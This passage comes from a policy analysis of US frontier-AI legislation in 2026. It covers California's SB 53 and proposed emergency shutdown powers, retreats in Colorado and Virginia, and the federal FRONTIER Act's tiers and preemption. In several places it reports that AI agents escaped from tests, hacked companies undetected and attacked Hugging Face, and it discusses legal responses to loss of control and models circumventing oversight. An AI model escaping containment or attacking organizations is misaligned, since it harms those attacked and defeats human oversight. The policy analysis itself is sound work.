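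To use the emergency power, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The developer could challenge the order in court. After each order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

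The limit on measures resembles the "least burdensome" test that largely defeated the EPA's ban on asbestos. California's version is better because a shutdown order would take effect before a court reviewed it, and because the evaluators would already have given the state evidence that the EPA usually lacked. A judge could still suspend an order within days if officials had not considered a milder alternative, such as cutting off one dangerous function.

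Other recommendations would fix gaps in SB 53 unrelated to emergencies. They would extend whistleblower protection to former employees and to contractors, whom legislators had removed in 2025. They would also treat a company that invests heavily in AI research as a large developer even if it has little revenue, according to a statement by AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing, in Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

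The report leaves some of the hardest questions to the legislature. In the same collection of statements, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI noted that the report does not settle who should select and pay the evaluators. According to CalMatters, the report suggests considering a system in which state officials assign them. Companies would have less influence over evaluators they had not chosen, but the state would need enough expertise to choose well.

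Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, promised to work quickly with legislators on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. He said companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Wiblin noticed that Becerra's list did not include the cap on self-improvement. The statement was short, so the omission may not mean he opposes the cap, but the cap is the most novel part of the plan and so the easiest to drop in negotiations.

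Timing is a further obstacle. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill takes effect at once but needs two-thirds of both houses. A bill from a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on December 7, which leaves them about two weeks to meet that deadline. Even if they met it in a special session, the law would take effect in late March 2027, before the criteria for verification organizations are due.

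Court challenges could follow. Wiblin expects companies to argue that California is violating their free speech rights, regulating beyond its borders, and denying them due process through the shutdown power. A mild disclosure law gives them less to challenge, which is one practical advantage over stronger laws.

### Retreats in Colorado and Virginia

Colorado, by contrast, loosened its AI rules before they took effect. Its AI Act of 2024 addressed discrimination by automated systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, and had little to do with catastrophic risk. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required those businesses to assess the systems' effects. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026, then replaced it with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices to people affected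 by automated decisions.

Crowding out cannot explain what happened in Colorado, because the strong law came first and the mild one replaced it. The decision rule set out earlier valued holding out for a strong rule at p0 × S, which assumed that the rule would survive once it had passed. Colorado shows that this assumption can fail, which makes holding out less valuable. Suppose a strong rule has a 50% chance of passing and, if it passes, a 60% chance of surviving. With S at 10, holding out is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3, the same as the mild rule on its own. Accepting the mild rule would then be no worse than holding out, even if it left no chance of passing a strong one.

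Virginia retreated at an earlier stage. A 2026 bill, SB 384, would originally have licensed independent verification organizations, but the enacted version only directs a legislative commission to study the idea. Virginia had no frontier AI law of its own that could have satisfied its legislators. They may have changed the bill because it is hard to license a profession that barely exists.

### The break-ins as a rival explanation

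By September 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from tests and attacked other organizations. An Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and several industry leaders had called for slower development. These events could explain California's turn toward stronger rules even if SB 53 had no influence.

Newsom's executive order supports that explanation. It cites agents that had hacked companies, some of them undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. It says these revelations led many Americans, and some people in the industry, to ask for stricter regulation. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise attributed his "change of tune" to growing public alarm.

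Incidents seem to have moved Newsom in a way that expert reports had not. In June 2025, his working group reported that model capabilities had advanced rapidly since his veto. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* recounts that the group's evidence included a test on which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virologists. The law that followed was SB 53. A year later there were attacks, and Newsom asked for a "kill switch".

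Presidential politics may have contributed. Curi (2026), in *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety*, describes Democratic contenders taking up public alarm about AI while Washington was deadlocked, including Newsom, who signed SB 53, and Pritzker, who signed SB 315. But Mowshowitz had offered presidential ambition as an explanation for Newsom's veto in 2024. If ambition influenced both of Newsom's decisions, Newsom's estimate of what voters wanted changed between them.

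Voters may have changed less than politicians. According to Wiblin, about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing of advanced AI even before the break-ins. So public support for a stronger rule had not collapsed after the state adopted a mild one, although a simple reading of the nudge experiments might suggest that it would. Support may have fallen a little, but there is no identical poll question from before SB 53 to compare with. The break-ins probably mattered mainly because they made an existing preference urgent.

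The incidents also don't explain every change. Illinois legislators approved audits before the attack on Hugging Face, and both of California's bills on auditors were already before the legislature in 2025. In the November recommendations, the new rules on containment, shutdown and loss of control follow the incidents closely, but the changes for contractors and for companies with little revenue do not. Critics had raised both problems in 2025, so these changes respond to old objections more than to anything learned from SB 53 in operation.

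The two explanations can also work together. After the attack, critics could point to a particular definition in an existing law and ask legislators to change it, which is easier than drafting a new law under pressure. But if California had had no frontier law in July 2026, it might have faced much greater pressure and passed something like SB 1047 within weeks. It is hard to know whether the easier amendment outweighed the weaker pressure.

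### What would tie later laws to SB 53

Shared wording is the easiest connection to establish between SB 53 and the later laws. The definitions in New York and Illinois came largely from SB 53, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring both laws. This shows that SB 53 made drafting easier and gave legislators evidence of what companies would accept, but it does not explain the stricter provisions. Shared wording can also weaken a law as well as strengthen it, and New York's incident definition replaced a broader one.

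Statements by legislators would be better evidence if they concerned the stricter provisions. For example, an Illinois legislator might have said that audits became acceptable because California had already made companies publish plans that could be audited. If any of the sixteen California Assembly members who voted against SB 1047 in 2024 vote for a stronger bill in 2027, their reasons could help test such a claim. Citing the Hugging Face attack would support the rival explanation, while saying that SB 53 cost less to follow than the industry had warned would support a ratchet.

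According to the information argument, reports filed under SB 53 will change the rules, but the public record does not yet show that they have. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and helped write the November recommendations, so confidential reports may have influenced them. Newsom's order, however, cites only "revelations" and "recently reported incidents".

The Department of Technology's yearly review of SB 53 also played no visible part. Newsom instead used an executive order and gave a different agency two months to do the work.

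There are small signs that SB 53 is building expertise in state government. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report about how to carry out the law, has joined the Office of Emergency Services. Others involved in the report went to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's working group, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, and Dean Ball is at OpenAI. If the state keeps losing specialists to the firms it supervises, its reporting office may gain experience but little independence from them.

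A fairer comparison will be possible in 2027, when some states will have had a disclosure law in force for a year and others will have none. Legislators in both groups saw the same break-ins, so if they pass audit requirements at about the same rate, the break-ins are probably the main cause. If states with disclosure laws pass them sooner, and their legislators point to filed reports or to gaps found in enforcing the law, the evidence for a ratchet will be much stronger. States that regulate early may also be those most worried about AI, so the comparison should account for how each legislature treated AI bills before SB 53.

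## 2025 to December 2026: federal bills that would set a floor or a ceiling

States can show whether mild AI laws lead to stronger ones only if Congress lets them pass both. In 2025, the main federal proposal would have blocked most state AI laws for ten years and replaced them with almost nothing. By the summer of 2026, members of both parties were offering audits and emergency powers in exchange for displacing a narrower set of state laws. In November, one of the proposal's two lead authors was working on a version that would displace only weaker state laws.

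### From a moratorium to an exchange

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium from President Trump's tax and spending bill. A second attempt, through the yearly defense bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling the Commerce Department to withhold part of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The order could cost states funding if they kept such laws, but only Congress could override the laws by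 statute.

In March 2026, the White House published a framework for national AI legislation, and on September 29 leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Neither changed any state's law. Members of Congress kept working on binding rules after the accord, although Malhotra and his co-authors had found that voluntary programs can weaken demand for strict rules.

The most serious federal proposals came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) reports that Trahan joined him because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April with unprecedented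 hacking abilities.

SB 53 also influenced the proposals. Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, found that the June draft had copied some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. State laws gave the two sides something to trade, much as they had in the reform of chemicals law. But Trahan cited a new model's capabilities as the reason, so the growth in the proposals is only partial evidence of a ratchet.

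### What the two bills would require

Both bills use SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations but otherwise go well beyond SB 53. The table compares SB 53 with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act.

| Subject | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
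| Quality of the framework | Developer decides | Commerce Department may set minimum quality | Commerce Department must set minimum requirements within 180 days |
| Outside checks | None required | Licensed IVO, at least twice a year | Yearly compliance audit; the largest developers also need continuing assessment by an IVO |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 15 days, including failed safeguards and loss of control without harm | Within 72 hours, including stolen weights and loss of control without harm |
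| Emergency orders | None | None | Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | Same, and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| Expiry | None | Three years | None |

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers of requirements. Every frontier developer would have to report incidents and publish a transparency report with each new model. Large frontier developers would also need a safety framework and an audit. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an IVO.

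These tiers would cover some companies that SB 53 does not. A laboratory earning $30 million a year and spending $2 billion over three years would need a safety framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. However, a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent only $800 million on AI over three years would need a framework only under SB 53. If the federal law displaced SB 53, that company would no longer have to publish one.

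The yearly audit checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the IVO assesses whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The IVO would report to the company and the government at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to say what it was doing about any recommended changes, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of that response.

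No provision clearly requires the company to make the changes. Bullock raised the same problem with the June draft. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action" and might use them to fill this gap, but a company could argue that the phrase concerns the conduct of IVOs.

The bill's standard could also permit considerable danger. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $500 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model could pass. Under SB 1047, the test would have been whether the risk was unreasonable, and a court might have found that it was, especially if the developer could have reduced it at little cost.

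The bill's definition of an incident would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it includes "loss of control" even if nobody is hurt, but the bill does not define that phrase. The June draft also covered any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures, which would have left less room to dispute whether the definition applied to agents that escaped a test.

### How an emergency order would work

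The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The possible harm would have to meet the same threshold as in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

A provisional order would take effect when the government served it and last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding.

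At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. A court could suspend a provisional order only over a constitutional claim, and could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would not have to prove that the order was the least burdensome option, a requirement that defeated most of the EPA's asbestos ban. By default, an order would also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

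The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause addresses a problem that arose in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's most advanced models were suspended for nearly three weeks. The clause would give companies a predictable process, but an official could still restrict a model for another reason, such as an ordinary export concern.

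### Where the federal bill asks for less

The FRONTIER Act is weaker than SB 53 in several places. SB 53 and the June draft both require a framework to cover risks from a company's internal use of its models, including a model circumventing oversight. The July bill dropped that requirement. Large developers would still have to send the government regular summaries of such risks, and IVOs would examine those risks at the largest companies.

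SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act bans only knowingly false statements in transparency reports and some misstatements to the government about IVO assessments. The Act would not cover a misleading press release, though general laws against deception still could.

The July bill also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms" from published documents. Much of a safety framework describes these mechanisms, so a company could withhold the most informative passages, and the public might learn less than it does now. The government would automatically receive the unredacted text, which it does not under SB 53.

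Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection. Its preemption clause does not mention whistleblowers either, so California's protection for them would probably remain in force.

Funding could also be a weakness. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would have run the system. CAISI currently receives $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security but authorizes no comparable sum. It provides for registration fees, and Congress would have to fund the rest separately.

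### The preemption clauses

The June draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development covers what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and apply their general laws.

The FRONTIER Act's clause is narrower. It stops states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. It preserves general laws, most regulation of AI use, laws that protect minors, and rules for state governments' own purchases and use of AI.

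The June preemption would end after three years, along with the transparency and audit requirements. Trahan's office said this would force Congress to return to the subject. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry clause, so its preemption would last until Congress repealed or amended it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) described the three-year limit in September 2026, but that limit comes from the June draft. Compared with that draft, the FRONTIER Act would let states legislate on more subjects but sets no date for them to regain authority over the rest.

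Both proposals leave a gap between the end of state requirements and the start of federal ones. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework, and the government would have 180 days to set up a way to receive incident reports. Under the June draft, states would lose their powers for three years, but the federal framework duty would apply for only about two of them. The FRONTIER Act sets no later starting date for its preemption clause, so states could lose the power to enforce their framework requirements up to a year before the federal one applied. A short amendment could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement began.

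The text, where a court would start, also leaves the meaning of "new" unclear. If it refers to duties that a state adds after the federal law passes, SB 53 might remain enforceable. But Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, which suggests that "new" means additional to the federal duties.

The bill also leaves unclear what states could do about smaller models. It defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so a state could argue that it can still require audits of a dangerous biology model trained below the threshold. But the clause on incident reporting covers incidents "involving an AI model" of any size, so a state might be able to require an audit of such a model but not a report when something went wrong.

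The federal government could not easily close that gap, because the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer operations, only Congress could extend the law to those models. SB 53, by contrast, requires an official to recommend changes in either direction each year, which California can then act on.

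### Four state laws under three federal texts

In November 2026, Politico reported that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only less stringent state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. The table applies the three approaches to laws that a state might pass.

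| Possible state law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Trahan's revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must report incidents within 48 hours | Falls for incidents before release; unclear afterwards | Falls | Survives if it counts as stricter |
| Developers must test models before release | Falls for three years | Falls if outsiders must test or approve; otherwise may survive | Survives if it counts as stricter |
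| Developers are strictly liable for catastrophic harm | Survives as common law; unclear as an AI statute | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Chatbots must not encourage minors to harm themselves | Unclear if compliance requires retraining | Survives | Probably survives |

#### Faster incident reports

Trahan's office said the June draft would replace California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier laws with a federal one. But the draft mostly left events after deployment to the states, so a state could argue that its deadline for reporting incidents still applied to released models. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers incident reporting, so California could not enforce the 48-hour deadline that Newsom's advisers recommend.

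#### Testing before release

The June draft clearly covers testing, because its definition of development includes evaluating a model before deployment. The FRONTIER Act is less clear. It would block a state from requiring an outside evaluation or making a developer get approval before release. But it does not list a duty on developers to test their own models, or a ban on releasing a dangerous one, among the state rules it would block. Read literally, the bill would stop California from shortening a reporting deadline but might let it enact SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases.

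Companies would contest that reading. They could point out that the bill lets states regulate AI use only if the state rules place no substantive duties on developers concerning "evaluation, or release". That condition limits one exception and is not itself a ban, but a court might take it as a sign of what Congress intended. The court could also decide that a state bar on release interfered with the federal system.

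The same uncertainty affects California's November recommendations. The state might keep its proposed minimum standards, emergency shutdown power and cap on AI research by AI systems, since the federal clause mentions none of them. But it would lose independent evaluators and incident reports, the main sources of evidence for using those powers. California could then order a shutdown but not require an evaluation, which would put it in a position much like the EPA's before 2016.

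#### Strict liability

Trahan's office said the June draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability, so judges could still adopt strict liability as Weil proposes. A statute imposing strict liability on AI developers would be more vulnerable to preemption, because a company could argue that the statute specifically regulated development. Such a statute would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, whose three areas do not include liability for harm.

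#### A chatbot rule for minors

Bullock doubts that states could save a law under the June draft merely by calling it a rule about use. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state rule would look like regulation of use if a chatbot company could comply by adding a filter, but a court might treat it as regulation of development if the company had to retrain its model. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by preserving laws that specifically protect minors.

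#### Deciding which law is stricter

The effect of Trahan's revision depends on how its final text defines "less stringent". Suppose a state requires incident reports within 48 hours but only for injuries, while federal law allows 72 hours but also covers loss of control that harms no one. If a court compared the laws provision by provision, the state's deadline could apply to injuries and the federal rule to everything else. If it compared them as a whole, it might rule that federal law overrides the state law because the state law covers fewer incidents.

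Who makes the comparison matters just as much. By default, judges would make it after a company sued or refused to comply. If Congress gave the decision to the Commerce Department, an administration opposed to state regulation could decide that few state laws are stricter than the federal one, and the floor could become a ceiling in practice. California already faces a version of this problem with car emissions. Congress could reduce the risk by preserving any state duty that a company can obey without breaking federal law.

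### When a federal ceiling could be worth accepting

The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, charged that the June draft would replace a floor set by the states with a federal ceiling. That is accurate for laws on AI development, but the ceiling would be higher than the current floor because every large developer would have to undergo outside assessment. Buzbee's objection that ceilings prevent later correction does not settle whether this would be a good trade.

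On the scale used earlier, SB 53 is worth 3 and a strong rule 10. Suppose the FRONTIER Act is worth 6 and, as a ceiling, rules out the strong rule. Without it, states keep a rule worth 3 and have some chance p of reaching 10, which is worth 3 + 7p on average. The ceiling is better only if p is below about 43%. A federal floor would be worth 6 + 4p, which is better than no federal law for any p below 1, as long as the floor passed and did not weaken the states' efforts.

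A federal floor may be harder to pass than a ceiling, because companies and Republicans have supported federal rules partly to get a single standard. If p is 30%, having no federal law is worth 5.1, the ceiling 6 and the floor 7.2. The ceiling therefore adds 0.9 and the floor 2.1, so pursuing the ceiling makes sense only if it is more than about 2.3 times as likely to pass as the floor. These figures probably overstate the harm from the FRONTIER Act, since a state release bar might survive it, but understate the harm from a permanent ceiling if AI risks keep growing.

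### Positions on a single standard

Obernolte and his co-sponsors argue that one national standard would give companies clear rules and avoid a patchwork of state laws. Trahan also promised developers a single standard in the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned in June that fifty sets of rules could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

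In mid-2026, only three states had frontier laws, and their disclosure rules were nearly identical. The case for uniform rules has become stronger since, because California may soon require licensed evaluators and minimum standards that other states do not. That case is strongest where states make incompatible demands, such as different designs for the same model.

The sponsors also argue that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This is the legitimacy argument for a policy core, and it applies to a ceiling as much as to a floor. A rule that both parties have agreed to may also be hard to strengthen. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and co-sponsor, called the FRONTIER Act "only the first step", but the bill would stop states from taking some further steps.

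Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The consumer advocacy groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge criticized its preemption. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Some industry groups also opposed the draft (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Washington Examiner, 2026), so preemption alone did not guarantee the industry's support.

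Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that tying states' hands "would be a generational mistake". He argued that state legislators had protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. His group had made a similar objection to adopting SB 53 as the federal standard. The FRONTIER Act would partly address that objection by letting officials update the minimum requirements for frameworks without waiting for Congress. But officials could not add a wholly new duty, nor could states in the three preempted areas.

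Bullock called the June draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but he thought it would do more harm than good as written and wanted to fix it. In its favor, he argued that only the federal government could build enough expertise to supervise frontier developers, and that this would take years. Federal rules could also require auditors to be licensed, which Illinois does not, and could demand more than SB 53 does of companies such as Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework Bullock considers bare and general.

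He objected that the draft would block state laws nobody had yet written. He expected states to pass rules between 2027 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026, as the dangers became harder to deny. Newsom's recommendations supported that forecast within months. Bullock would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reporting would displace only state rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act came close to this in July, but it lacks the expiry date that would have limited the damage if the federal rules proved too weak.

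OpenAI has long called for federal rules, but after the Hugging Face attack it also asked California to strengthen SB 53. These positions are compatible if OpenAI sees state law as a temporary substitute for federal rules. Its support for a stronger SB 53 does not mean it would defend the law against federal preemption.

Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". By October it was showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which would override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, essentially the FRONTIER Act's three areas. Whether the draft is consistent with the June statement depends on whether its federal rules are strong enough to justify overriding state laws.

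Anthropic's proposed framework is broad in some respects. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. A laboratory with no revenue could therefore qualify, whereas the FRONTIER Act's definition of a large developer requires both revenue and spending. The draft also includes safety tests and whistleblower protection.

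It would give the government less power to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The danger would have to be imminent and involve more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

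Amodei went further on November 30. He proposed risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent tests. He also suggested a possible 60-to-90-day waiting period before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders instead have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Legislators can now treat mandatory testing as a middle position, which would have been difficult in 2024.

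Agreement has also widened. In September 2026, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party audits. California would not require audits in 2025. If Liccardo is right, audits are now among the policies with broad agreement in Congress, and the main dispute is whether states may require more.

### After the November elections

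In the elections, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, so they will write the next bill after they take control in January 2027. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Democrats will also hold 30 governorships and have won full control of six more states, so more states may try to go beyond SB 53.

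The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January unless it passes first. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a combined bill ready for a House vote in December. By December 1, he had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may advance the revision without him.

Other proposals compete with it. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. Which state laws survive will depend on the exact wording of a bill, which an outline doesn't provide. The difference between "development" and three named subjects showed this over the summer. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* also mentions a Senate draft on catastrophic risk by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

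A Democratic majority makes a federal floor more likely but does not guarantee one. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Trump could also veto the bill, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described his White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 67 senators if all vote. Trahan may therefore still need Obernolte's support, and she can offer him preemption in return.

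California could change that negotiation by passing Newsom's recommendations first. In July, the FRONTIER Act would have raised the standard in every state. But if California enacts rules on licensed evaluators and a 48-hour reporting deadline, the same bill would block them, and Californian members of Congress would have to defend that to their voters.
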